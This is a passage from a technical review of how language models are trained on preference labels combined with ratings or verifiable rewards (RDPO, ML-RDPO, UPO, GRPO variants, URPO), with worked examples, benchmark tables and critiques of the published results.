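The term β log Z(x) causes difficulty because it cancels in DPO but not when the policy fits single scores. UNA leaves it out, which is correct only if Z(x) = 1. In the running example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a perfect fit to rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would need probabilities of 2.46, 0.91 and 0.33, which sum to 3.7 instead of 1. The closest valid policy in squared error takes A 50% of the time, B 32% and C 18%, while the optimal policy takes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

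Wang and colleagues put the scores and the implicit rewards on a common scale before training. This can shift all rewards by the same amount, but Z(x) varies by prompt, so an easy question on which every answer scores well needs a different shift from a hard one.

The omission matters less for a language model with only a few scored responses per prompt, because probability can shift to or from the unscored responses. The policy can then make two good answers both more likely, or two bad ones both less likely, which a loss based on gaps can't ensure. But which answers count as good then depends on where the developer sets zero. If scores run from 0 to 1, even the worst response has a target of zero, which keeps its probability the same as under the reference policy. If they run from −1 to 1, the worst response has a negative target, so the policy would make it less likely.

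Wang and colleagues report that UNA did better than DPO on several benchmarks, and better than KTO, a method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. UNA can also replace proximal policy optimisation in the two-stage pipeline, with the reward model supplying the scores. This removes the need to keep a value network in memory.

### A separate term for the ratings

Viano and colleagues' other main method, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss intact and adds a squared error for the ratings:

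L = −log σ(u) + (g − u)² / (2V)

The "ML" stands for maximum likelihood. The method assumes that each rating gap equals the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V. A small V means the developer trusts the ratings. The method also assumes that the label and the rating gap are independent given the two responses. The probability of observing both is then the product of their separate probabilities, and its negative logarithm is the sum above, apart from a constant.

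With a true gap of 1, the average loss over many annotators is lowest when

σ(u) − σ(1) + (u − g)/V = 0

If g is also 1, the solution is u = 1 for every V. The labels and the ratings agree, and ML-RDPO doesn't count them twice. If g is 3, the solution is a compromise, with u about 2.8 for V = 1 and about 1.8 for V = 10.

A gap of 3 could come from a rater's mistake or from correct ratings on a scale three times as wide, and ML-RDPO has no factor like NVIDIA's η to convert between scales. Changing V doesn't solve this, since it only changes how strongly a target in the wrong units influences the policy. A developer could replace g with ηg and estimate η from pairs that have both ratings and several labels.

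Because the first term needs only preference labels and the second needs only ratings, the two kinds of data can easily come from different pairs of responses. For example, a code assistant could learn from users' votes on one set of programs and test scores on another. RDPO, by contrast, needs both a label and ratings for every pair. When ratings are missing, Viano and colleagues propose estimating them with a model fitted to the available ratings, but this brings back the separate reward model that DPO was meant to avoid.

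### The gap as a weight

The last option is to multiply a pair's loss by a weight w that grows with the rating gap. If a proportion p of annotators prefer response a, the pair's average loss is

L = −w [ p log σ(u) + (1 − p) log σ(−u) ]

The weighted loss has gradient w( σ(u) − p ) with respect to u, so changing a positive weight w scales the gradient but leaves the minimum at σ(u) = p. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a tabular policy can match p on every pair at once. That policy minimizes every pair's loss, so it remains optimal under any set of positive weights. An offset, by contrast, moves the minimum of each pair's loss.

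This argument requires soft labels, or many hard ones, and a weight that doesn't depend on which response won. Weights do matter when training stops early or when the policy can't match every pair, for example because its network is too small or the preferences are circular. If the labels never disagree, u has no finite limit, and the weights determine which pairs' responses move apart fastest.

The table shows where each loss is lowest for a pair with a true gap of 1. In the first two columns of results, 73% of annotators prefer the better response, and in the last column, all of them do. RDPO and RIPO have β₁ = β, and RPO has η = 1.

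| Loss | Rating gap 1 | Rating gap 3 | Rating gap 1, labels all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with or without weights | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| RDPO | 2 | 4 | no limit |
| RIPO | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Distilled DPO and RPO | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, apply weights to planning problems in which the solver has to choose what to include. In the orienteering problem, for example, it collects as many prizes as it can on a route of limited length. As in POCCO, the policy builds several solutions to each problem and a program scores them exactly, so the training pairs are fresh rather than offline. There is no reference policy, and u is β times the difference in log-probability, with a partial correction for the number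 of steps. The weight of a pair is

w = 1 + ρ g / ḡ

where ḡ is the average gap in the batch and ρ is 0.5 or 1, depending on the problem. (The paper writes λ for ρ and α for β.)

They motivate the weight with two pairs, using β = 0.05. In the first, the better solution scores 10 more, and the policy gives both solutions about the same probability. In the second, the better solution scores only 0.01 more, but its log-probability is 50 lower than the other solution's. The unweighted loss pushes with a strength of 0.50 on the first pair and 0.92 on the second, so it pushes harder on the pair with the trivial score difference. If these two pairs were the whole batch and ρ were 1, the weights would change the strengths to 1.50 and 0.93.

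The loss that they actually train with has a further term:

L = −w log σ(u) − log σ(−u)

The second term acts as one vote for the worse solution against w votes for the better one, so the pair has a soft label with odds of w to 1, and the loss is lowest at u = log w. With ρ = 1, this target is 0.69 for an average gap, 2.40 for a gap ten times as large, and 0.01 for a gap one-hundredth of the average. Despite the method's name, the reward gap sets a target for u as well as a weight, and the target for near-ties is close to zero.

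The table gives the average prize in the orienteering problem. The first three policies trained on maps with 100 places and then solved larger maps without further training.

| Solver | 100 places | 500 places | 1,000 places | 2,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted preference labels | 33.26 | 35.7 | 41.2 | 49.0 |
| POMO, trained with REINFORCE | 33.15 | 65.1 | 79.3 | 99.4 |
| Reward-weighted | 33.29 | 74.9 | 99.6 | 134.6 |
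| Reward-weighted, with further training | 33.30 | 83.5 | 121.3 | 175.4 |
| Compass, a conventional solver | 33.13 | 81.1 | 115.7 | 166.7 |

The gap information made almost no difference on maps of the size used in training, but on maps with 2,000 places, the reward-weighted policy collected nearly three times as much as the unweighted one. The policy beat Compass on large maps only after further training at each size. That training included a stage that taught the policy to imitate its own best solutions and didn't use the preference loss.

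On the other problems, the improvement was less consistent than the paper claims. On the knapsack problem with 2,000 items, the reward-weighted policy did far better than the unweighted one (503 versus 230) and also beat POMO (472), but POMO was slightly ahead with 500 and 1,000 items. On a routing problem with random prizes and 500 places, the unweighted policy had a slightly lower cost than the reward-weighted one (16.56 versus 16.60).

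The vote for the worse solution may explain part of the gains. Unweighted hard labels push the policy towards certainty even when two solutions are nearly tied, which could make it less reliable on unfamiliar maps. During training, the average score of the unweighted policy's solutions fluctuated. Both weighted versions were steadier, and the one with the vote for the worse solution was the steadiest.

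### Tests on language models

Viano and colleagues tested their methods on three language models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The training data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the responses. They compared RDPO, RIPO and ML-RDPO with six other methods:

- DPO, IPO and SimPO use only the labels. SimPO drops the reference policy and divides log-probabilities by response length.
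- Distilled DPO uses only the ratings.
- RPO and MAPPO use both. MAPPO is DPO with the rejected response's β multiplied by the rating gap.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts. On ArenaHard, RDPO came first with all three models (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr). On AlpacaEval, it came second or third, while ML-RDPO came first with Mistral and Zephyr and RPO came first with Llama. No method that used only labels or only ratings came first in any test.

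The researchers chose β₁ and V by trying five values of each on Zephyr, with β = 0.1. The win rates on AlpacaEval have standard errors of about 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, except for the lowest, where it is 0.5:

| β₁ in RDPO | Win rate | V in ML-RDPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.68% | 1 | 2.43% |
| 1/10 | 23.38% | 1/10 | 17.68% |
| 1/40 | 17.83% | 1/50 | 19.07% |
| 1/100 | 16.04% | 1/100 | 23.45% |
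| 1/125 | 15.17% | 1/200 | 19.59% |

These win rates were probably measured against GPT-4, although the caption gives the opponent as the starting model. The starting model scores only 15.11%, and it should score about 50% against a copy of itself.

Viano and colleagues used the best values, β₁ = 1/10 and V = 1/100, for all three models. The AlpacaEval results for Zephyr are therefore somewhat inflated, because the settings were chosen using the same test. ML-RDPO's best score is about two standard errors above the scores at neighbouring settings, so some of that difference could be luck. The results for Llama and Mistral don't have this problem.

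A more serious concern is that the DPO baseline may have been poorly tuned. With β₁ = 1, each rating point adds only 0.1 to the offset, so RDPO is nearly the same as DPO, yet this setting left Zephyr at 11.68%, worse than before training. DPO used the same β and learning rate, so it probably did badly too. A lower learning rate might have narrowed RDPO's lead.

ML-RDPO's advantage over Distilled DPO is also hard to attribute to the labels. With V = 1/100, a rating gap of 1 pushes with a strength of 100 at the start of training, while the label pushes with a strength of 0.5. In the worked example with a rating gap of 3, the loss would be lowest at u = 2.998. At this setting, ML-RDPO is essentially Distilled DPO with its loss multiplied by a larger constant. But Viano and colleagues trained Distilled DPO at one-tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, which they say it needed to perform well. The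 difference in training settings seems a likelier cause of the advantage than the label term.

The labels could have added little in any case, because in this dataset they come from the same source as the ratings. If GPT-4 gave one response an 8 and the other a 6, a label favouring the first adds no information. The shared source also breaks ML-RDPO's assumption that labels and ratings are independent. The main experiments are good evidence that keeping the size of a rating gap helps, but weak evidence about combining human comparisons with scores from a different source.

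In further tests, the labels did contain information that the ratings lacked. Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of the pairs and left the labels alone. On Llama, RDPO's performance barely dropped with β₁ = 1/10 but fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40. The worked example suggests why. With many labels per pair, a true gap of 1 and a swapped rating gap of −1, the loss is lowest at u = 0 when β₁ = 1/10, which cancels the preference, and at u = −3 when β₁ = 1/40, which reverses it. With random noise in the ratings instead of swaps, the two settings performed about equally well on all three models when the noise was low, and β₁ = 1/10 did better when it was high.

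Viano and colleagues correctly conclude that some β₁ makes RDPO at least as good as DPO, however bad the ratings are. This is not very reassuring, because a large enough β₁ turns RDPO into DPO. A developer still has to find out how good the ratings are. On Mistral, ML-RDPO beat DPO even when only half of the pairs had ratings.

The benefit of ratings was larger on three small models, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, for which the researchers retuned all the methods. RDPO won more than 90% of comparisons against each starting model. RPO and RIPO did best on the smallest model and RDPO on the largest. ML-RDPO did worse than these three but always beat DPO and Distilled DPO. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best β₁ was 0.005, which implies twenty times as much trust in the ratings as on the larger models. The ratings were no more accurate for the small model,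 so the best β₁ must depend on more than how far the ratings can be trusted. Viano and colleagues' theory ignores the optimisation process and doesn't explain the difference, so a developer can't safely reuse a setting at a different model size.

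## Adding a reward-maximising term to a preference term

The losses in the previous section use ratings to decide how far apart the policy should push two responses. A developer can also leave the preference loss alone and add a second term that favours responses with high rewards:

L = preference loss − c × reward term

The weight c sets the balance between the preference term and the reward-maximising term. ML-RDPO also sums two terms, but its second term fits the policy's implicit rewards to the ratings. A reward-maximising term instead moves probability towards the highest-scoring responses, so the preference labels and the scalar rewards can measure different things. For example, annotators may compare how helpful two answers are while a program scores how easy they are to read.

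### Auxiliary rewards in an offline loss

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, wanted to control qualities that preference labels rarely cover, such as reading level. Their method, UPO, trains on a fixed dataset with the loss

L = preference loss − c · average over responses of exp( ωA(x, y)/β ) log π(y|x)

The advantage A(x, y) is the response's auxiliary reward R(x, y) minus V(x), the value that a small network predicts for the prompt. The weight ω sets how much the auxiliary reward counts. (ω and c are α and γ in the paper.) The preference loss can be DPO, but the main experiments use KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs.

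Without the exponential factor, the second term would be ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's responses. The factor makes the policy imitate the better ones more strongly. With ω = β, a response that scores 0.5 above the prediction has a weight of 1.65, and one that scores 0.5 below it has a weight of 0.61.

According to their Theorem A.3, the optimal policy for the combined objective is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( [ r(x, y) + ωA(x, y) ] / β )

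where r is the hidden reward behind the preferences. V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels, and the policy maximises r + ωR with the usual KL penalty.

The theorem doesn't cover the training loss. Its proof replaces the preference loss with the expected preference reward and adds a penalty of KL(π ‖ π_R), where π_R is the best policy for the auxiliary reward alone. Training uses KL(π_R ‖ π) instead, because the dataset is enough to estimate it. A preference loss such as DPO is also a different function from a KL-regularised expected reward. The two have the same optimum, but because their shapes differ, adding the same second term to each can lead to different optimal policies.

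Suppose there are two responses, a and b, with a uniform reference policy and β = ω = 1. Annotators prefer a to b 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1, and the auxiliary reward also scores a higher by 1. The theorem adds the two rewards, so its optimal policy chooses response a 88% of the time. With DPO as the preference loss and a dataset sampled from the reference policy, the trained loss here instead averages the policies that its two terms would produce separately. Each of those policies chooses a 73% of the time, so the combined policy does too, whatever the value of c. If the auxiliary reward favours b by 1 instead, the theorem's optimal policy chooses a 50% of the time, but the trained loss can lead to anything between 27% and 73%, depending on c.

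A separate term has an advantage when the signals conflict. MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO from Zhou and colleagues, subtracts the auxiliary reward gap inside the logistic function, much as RDPO does with ratings. When the auxiliary reward strongly favours the rejected response, the update shrinks towards zero but never changes direction, so with one label per pair the policy can't learn to favour the rejected response. UPO weights each response separately, so its auxiliary term can make a rejected response more likely. Such conflicts were common in the training data, where 22% of the chosen responses were less safe than the rejected ones and 54% were harder to read.

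Badrinath and colleagues trained five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters on three public conversation datasets. The readability reward was 1 for text at or below a fourth-grade reading level, fell steadily with each grade, and was 0 from the ninth grade up. The safety reward was 1 minus the highest of six probabilities from a classifier for toxicity, threats, insults and similar content. The total reward gave safety a weight of 0.95 and readability 0.05.

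The table gives averages over the five models. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with the dataset's chosen response. An answer counts as a violation if the classifier rated it less safe than that response.

| Method | Win rate against chosen response | Violations on the least safe 10% of prompts | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 29.4% | 36.2% | 7.60 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 9.09 |
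| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 8.71 |
| Offline PPO, preferences only | 31.7% | 36.6% | 8.14 |
| Offline PPO, both signals | 29.4% | 37.1% | 8.27 |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 7.46 |

UPO improved greatly on KTO in all three columns, but much of the improvement could come from imitation rather than the auxiliary rewards. KTO made the models worse than fine-tuning alone did, especially the small ones, which tended to ramble. UPO brought the reading grade back to roughly where it was after fine-tuning, although readability made up only 5% of the reward. Fewer than 5% of the dataset's responses were unsafe, so most had similar safety rewards and similar weights in the loss.

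The relative sizes of the two terms support the same conclusion. As the formulas are written, KTO's gradient with respect to a response's log-probability is at most β/4, or 0.025 for a typical β of 0.1. Badrinath and colleagues used c = 0.5, so the auxiliary term contributes 0.5 for a response of average reward, twenty times KTO's maximum. A control with equal weights on all responses would show how much the rewards add. The rewards probably contributed to the safety result, where UPO did clearly better than fine-tuning alone.

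### Group relative policy optimisation

UPO can only reweight responses that are already in its dataset. Online methods score fresh responses from the policy, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common choice for mathematics and code. It has no critic. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, a program scores them, and each response i gets the advantage

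A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As in PPO, clipping limits how far each token's probability can move in one round, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens.

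Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem and two of them are correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

### Pairs from the same group

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, add a preference term to GRPO without collecting any preferences. Within each group, every response whose reward exceeds another's by more than a set margin becomes the winner of a pair. The two correct answers in the example each beat six wrong ones, which gives 12 pairs. The preference term uses a length-normalised version of DPO's implicit reward gap:

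z = β [ ( ℓ(winner) − ℓ_ref(winner) ) − ( ℓ(loser) − ℓ_ref(loser) ) ]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The policy then maximises

GRPO objective + c · average over pairs of log σ(z)

The real rewards had three parts, weighted 2 for correctness, 0.9 for the required format and 1 for stating an accurate level of confidence. A wrong answer given with low confidence can therefore rank above one given with high confidence, if their rewards differ by more than the margin.

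Yari and Koto trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with groups of eight responses. They tested each model with eight attempts per problem. The table gives results in percent, with GRPO first and AMIR-GRPO second. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 83.6 → 83.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
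| OlympiadBench, pass@1 | 26.4 → 27.0 | 36.2 → 36.4 | 22.2 → 22.7 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 |
| AMC23, pass@4 | 52.3 → 53.5 | 63.7 → 73.1 | 39.2 → 48.2 |
| LiveMathBench, pass@4 | 27.3 → 39.2 | 41.7 → 45.1 | 20.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K itself, both Qwen models got slightly worse. On the six other benchmarks, all three models improved at every k. This consistency is encouraging, but some of the benchmarks are small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the 3B model's improvement at pass@1 was from two correct answers out of 240 to five. Yari and Koto report no error bars or repeated training runs. They also compared values of β on the same benchmarks, and if they used those comparisons to choose the reported settings, the gains are somewhat inflated. Adding the preference term to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens, also raised the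 7B model's pass@1, from 3.7% to 7.1% on AIME 2025 and from 29.1% to 33.2% on LiveMathBench.

### Where the gain could come from

The pairs come from the same scores that GRPO already uses, so they can't contain new information about quality. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO is already a contrastive loss, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, its gradient is a positively weighted sum of differences between correct and wrong responses. Yari and Koto's argument that GRPO wastes information by reducing many possible pairs to eight advantages is therefore misleading for these rewards.

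The example with eight answers shows why. Suppose each of the 12 pairs pushes its correct answer up and its wrong answer down with a strength of 0.289. Each correct answer is in six pairs, so it is pushed up by 1.73 in total, and each wrong answer is in two, so it is pushed down by 0.58. These are GRPO's advantages. The added term pushes on the same 12 pairs, and at the start of training, when every z is zero, it also pushes on every pair with equal strength.

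The two terms differ later, when GRPO pushes equally on every pair in a group, while the preference term pushes harder on pairs the policy ranks wrongly and less on those it already separates well. This weighting could keep the policy from concentrating on a few familiar solutions, and a test on AMC23 is consistent with that. Yari and Koto let the original 3B model and the two trained versions try each problem 16 times. The published percentages correspond to 34 problems solved by at least one of the three models. Of these, the original model solved 30, the GRPO version 26 and the AMIR-GRPO version 32. Apparently, standard GRPO narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, and the added preference term prevented that.

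The reward margin may also help by filtering out near-ties. Suppose all eight answers are correct and well formatted, but four state a confidence of 90% and four state 95%. Their rewards differ by 0.0075. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages become +1 and −1, larger in size than the −0.58 for a wrong answer in the earlier example. *Follow the Winners* (2026) says some variants of GRPO drop the division partly because it overcredits nearly identical responses in this way. AMIR-GRPO keeps the division, but with a margin above 0.0075, its preference term would exclude this group.

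Yari and Koto also claim that the preference term corrects a length bias in GRPO, which spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over many tokens. But their term averages log-probabilities over tokens, so it spreads the penalty the same way. In two tests, wrong answers became only 1% and 3% shorter. Handling length better may still be worthwhile. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) learned during training how much weight to give long and short responses, and raised average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points over GRPO.

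Other researchers have also got better results by using the same scores differently. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced a reward model's scores with their ranks and reached comparable quality in far fewer steps than GRPO on tasks such as summarisation. *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) describes a system that built as many as 80 pairs per training state from existing scores. The results of DPO on these pairs varied less between random seeds than those of the other reinforcement learning methods tested, and the paper points to the larger number of updates from each state. AMIR-GRPO's gains are therefore plausible, but the experiments don't separate the possible causes. Comparing it with GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation, or with near-ties removed from GRPO's groups, would help to separate them.

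### Balancing the two terms

A fixed c is simple, but the right value depends on the units of both terms and changes as training reduces one loss faster than the other. Badrinath and colleagues acknowledge that finding good weights may take several compute-intensive training runs. On the 13B model, raising c from 0.3 to 0.5 had no clear effect. Violations rose from 20.1% to 23.8%, which is within the margin of error, though a larger weight on safety should lower them.

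GRPO avoids one problem because dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages independent of the reward's units. Yari and Koto also adjust c during training, raising or lowering it to keep the preference term's share of the total loss within a target range. They report neither the range nor the reward margin.

However, the value of a loss is a poor measure of its influence. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so before the first update on a new batch, GRPO's loss is zero apart from the KL penalty, even if its gradient is large. The preference loss is 0.69 at the start of training. A rule that compares these values would therefore reduce c, as if the preference term dominated. Comparing gradient sizes would avoid this problem.

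Even well-matched gradients can oppose each other. This is a minor concern in AMIR-GRPO because both terms rank responses by the same scores, but with human labels the terms can conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the reward is (10, 0), and the negative gradient of the preference loss is (−0.8, 0.6). A small step along their sum, (9.2, 0.6), raises the reward but makes the preference loss worse. If the reward gradient were (1, 0) instead, the sum would be (0.2, 0.6), and a small step along it would improve both.

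*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies the same difficulties with any weighted sum of correctness, safety and user preference: developers have to tune the weights, the components may conflict, and one component may dominate the gradient. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) adjusts each training step to reduce conflict between several preference losses while respecting weights that the developer chooses. The method provably converges to a point where no small change would improve every loss at once. Many such points exist, so the developer still has to decide which objective matters more.

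### When tests and people disagree

Consider the code assistant again. Program A passes the tests and B doesn't, but 73% of users prefer B, perhaps because its interface is better. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. Let q be the probability that the policy writes A. The sum of expected reward and the preference term is

q + c [ 0.27 log q + 0.73 log(1 − q) ]

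The best policy writes A 93% of the time when c = 0.1, 52% when c = 1, and 29% when c = 10. If every user preferred B, the best policy would write A with probability 1 − c, and would never write it once c reached 1.

When the reward and the preferences disagree, a policy trained on the sum therefore randomises. At c = 1, about half the users get a program that fails the tests and the other half get one that most people like less. The sum would favour a program that does well on both measures, but training can only reinforce such a program after the policy has produced one.

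A developer may instead want correctness first and popularity second, which no fixed c guarantees. The developer could use users' votes only to choose between programs that pass the tests. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) provides some evidence for conditional rules of this kind. It trained two versions of the same model, one with DPO on pairs that favoured brevity and the other with GRPO on a reward that depended on the type of question. DPO reduced the model's ability to chain several facts together by nearly a third, because the shorter of two correct answers is usually less thorough. GRPO improved all four measured qualities. The versions differed in their algorithm as well as their feedback, so the conditional reward may not account for the whole difference.

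Some methods avoid choosing a single weight before training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a separate output head for each objective, so users can set the weights when they run it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a partial order, which can leave two responses unranked when the verifiers conflict.

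Giving priority to the tests isn't always right, though. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats both verifiable rewards and learned reward models as proxies for what the developer wants. If users consistently prefer programs that fail a test, the test may be wrong.

### Joint training on verifiable rewards and preferences

AMIR-GRPO uses no human comparisons, and UPO's auxiliary rewards come from a classifier and a readability formula. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of training one language model on both verifiable rewards and preference data. The preferences came from five public datasets and included both human and AI judgements. The training data also included about 105,000 maths problems, 14,000 coding problems and 180,000 open-ended instructions.

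All the data pass through a single GRPO loop, but the reward depends on the type of prompt:

- For maths and coding problems, a program checks the answer.
- For preference data, the model reads a question with several ready-made responses and writes a score for each. Its reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that it orders correctly minus the share that it gets the wrong way round. If it orders two of three pairs correctly, τ is 0.33.
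- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses and then scores them itself. Those scores are the rewards.

The preferences train the model as a judge and do not directly change the probabilities of the responses that people compared. They influence its answers through the scores it gives itself and through the parameters it uses for both judging and answering. The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended instructions so that the model can learn to judge before it relies on its own scores.

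This design largely avoids the problem of balancing units. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, which puts test results and values of τ on the same scale, and the mix of prompts sets the balance between them. No response receives both a test result and a human judgement, so the two can't conflict directly and the code assistant's dilemma doesn't arise.

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO using a separate reward model trained on the preference data. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored higher than this baseline on AlpacaEval (44.84 versus 42.24) and on average in maths (35.66 versus 32.66). On Qwen3-8B, it scored higher on AlpacaEval (39.25 versus 36.77) but slightly lower in maths (39.57 versus 39.75). URPO training collapsed on the original Llama 3.1 8B and worked only on a version that had already received extensive extra training on reasoning.

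The paper then varies the data mix for Qwen2.5-7B. RewardBench measures how well a model judges other responses. The paper doesn't report every score for every mix.

| Preferences : reasoning : instructions | AlpacaEval | Maths average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | not reported |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | not reported | not reported | 62.39 |

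Lu and colleagues report scores of 85.15 on RewardBench and 44.84 on AlpacaEval, but these come from models trained on different data mixes, and the model that scored 85.15 on RewardBench followed instructions much worse than the other. Removing the reasoning problems from training hurt maths badly but had very little effect on judging. The model trained without preference data lost its ability to judge well, and the paper doesn't report how well it answered questions, which would show what the preference data added to the verifiable rewards.

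*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines verifiable rewards with examples of human work instead of comparisons. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's responses from the human ones, and the policy earns reward for being correct and for writing responses that are hard to distinguish from human ones. The method suits tasks such as fixing bugs, where a patch can pass every test but look nothing like what a programmer would write.

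## How much a second kind of label can help

Few experiments so far isolate what a second kind of label adds. Another way to estimate this is to use statistical theory to calculate how much feedback a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

### What a label reveals about a gap

Preference labels reveal the size of a value gap only through how often annotators disagree, so wide gaps are hard to measure. With κ = 1, annotators prefer the better option 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6. All 100 labels in a set would agree 51% of the time with a gap of 5 and 78% of the time with a gap of 6, so unanimity is weak evidence for one gap over the other. Telling these two gaps apart takes roughly 500 to 1,500 labels, while about 20 are enough to tell a gap of 1 from a tie.

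Ratings don't have this weakness if their noise stays the same as the gap widens. If annotators prefer the better option with probability p, one label carries p(1 − p) of statistical information about the gap. A rating gap whose noise has variance V carries 1/V. When the two are independent, their information adds. The table shows how many judgements a learner needs to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.5, if the noise in each rating gap has a standard deviation of 2. In the last column, each judgement includes both a label and a rating gap.

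| True gap | Annotators who prefer the better option | Labels alone | Rating gaps alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 | 16 | 11 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 | 16 | 16 |

When the two options in a pair are nearly tied, ratings and preference labels are equally useful here, and combining them cuts the number needed of each by half. The ratings provide nearly all the information when the gap is wide.

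A learner doesn't always need to measure wide gaps exactly, though. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, mistaking a gap of 5 for 6 lowers the policy's chance of giving the worse response from 0.7% to 0.2%. The exact size matters more when the learner has to average good and bad outcomes, as in the earlier gamble.

### The guarantee for DPO

The same problem appears in the known guarantee for DPO, which Viano and colleagues take from earlier work. It limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-regularised objective:

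shortfall ≤ constant × √( C · E_DPO ), where E_DPO = c Rmax² e^(4Rmax) log(|Π|/δ) / N

The rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, N is the number of labels, |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and c is a constant. C measures how poorly the dataset covers the responses a policy might give. If there is one prompt and some policy always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 100.

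For Rmax = 5, the exponential factor is about 485 million inside the square root, or 22,000 after taking the root. It arises because the labels determine probabilities, which the learner has to convert back into value gaps. At a gap of 5, the logistic curve is so flat that a small error in the probability becomes an error about 150 times as large in the gap. The factor of 22,000 is roughly the square of 150, which suggests that the guarantee is loose.

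It is also too weak to describe real training. The squared error in a gap can't exceed 100, because the analysis keeps both the true and the learned gap between −5 and 5. Even if c and the logarithm were both 1, E_DPO would stay above that limit until the dataset had 121 million labels. Developers get useful policies from DPO with far fewer labels.

### What accurate ratings change

For RDPO, which uses the rating gap as an offset in the DPO loss, the guarantee depends on the average squared error of the rating gaps:

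Err = E[ ( true gap − rating gap )² ]

The average is over pairs of responses drawn from the policy that generated the data. Viano and colleagues prove that if the developer sets β₁ = β · Err / E_DPO, then with probability at least 1 − δ

shortfall ≤ constant × √( C · min{ E_DPO, Err } )

When the ratings are accurate, Err replaces E_DPO and the exponential factor disappears. When they are poor, the guarantee is the same as DPO's, apart from a constant.

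The proof treats the policy's implicit reward as a weighted average of what the labels and the ratings imply. The ratings get a share s = β/(β + β₁), and the squared error of the average is at most

2(1 − s)² E_DPO + 2s² Err

If E_DPO is 4 and Err is 1, the best share is 0.8 and the limit is 1.6. If both are 1, the best share is 0.5 and the limit is 1, no better than either source alone. The factors of 2 allow for both sources erring in the same direction. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, the combined error would be half as large. The theorem therefore guarantees a policy about as good as the better source would give, but does not show whether the combination can beat both.

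This guarantee holds however corrupted the ratings are, but how much it protects depends on β₁. Suppose E_DPO is 1 and Err is 100. With the prescribed β₁ = 100β, the limit is about 2, but with β₁ = β it is 50.5. Corruption also adds more error when the rating gap is large. Reversing a gap of 1 adds a squared error of 4 for that pair, while reversing a gap of 4 adds 64.

Even a developer who knew Err couldn't rely on the formula for E_DPO to set β₁. Assuming c and the logarithm are at least 1, the formula gives a β₁ at least 121,000 times smaller than β when Rmax = 5, Err = 1 and there are 100,000 preference labels. Yet the best setting in the Zephyr experiments was β₁ = β. The theorem is more useful for deciding which way to adjust β₁. E_DPO shrinks as preference labels accumulate but Err doesn't, so β₁ should grow in proportion to the number of those labels. Ratings with a fixed error therefore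 help most when preference labels are scarce.

ML-RDPO, which adds a squared error for the ratings to the DPO loss, has a different guarantee:

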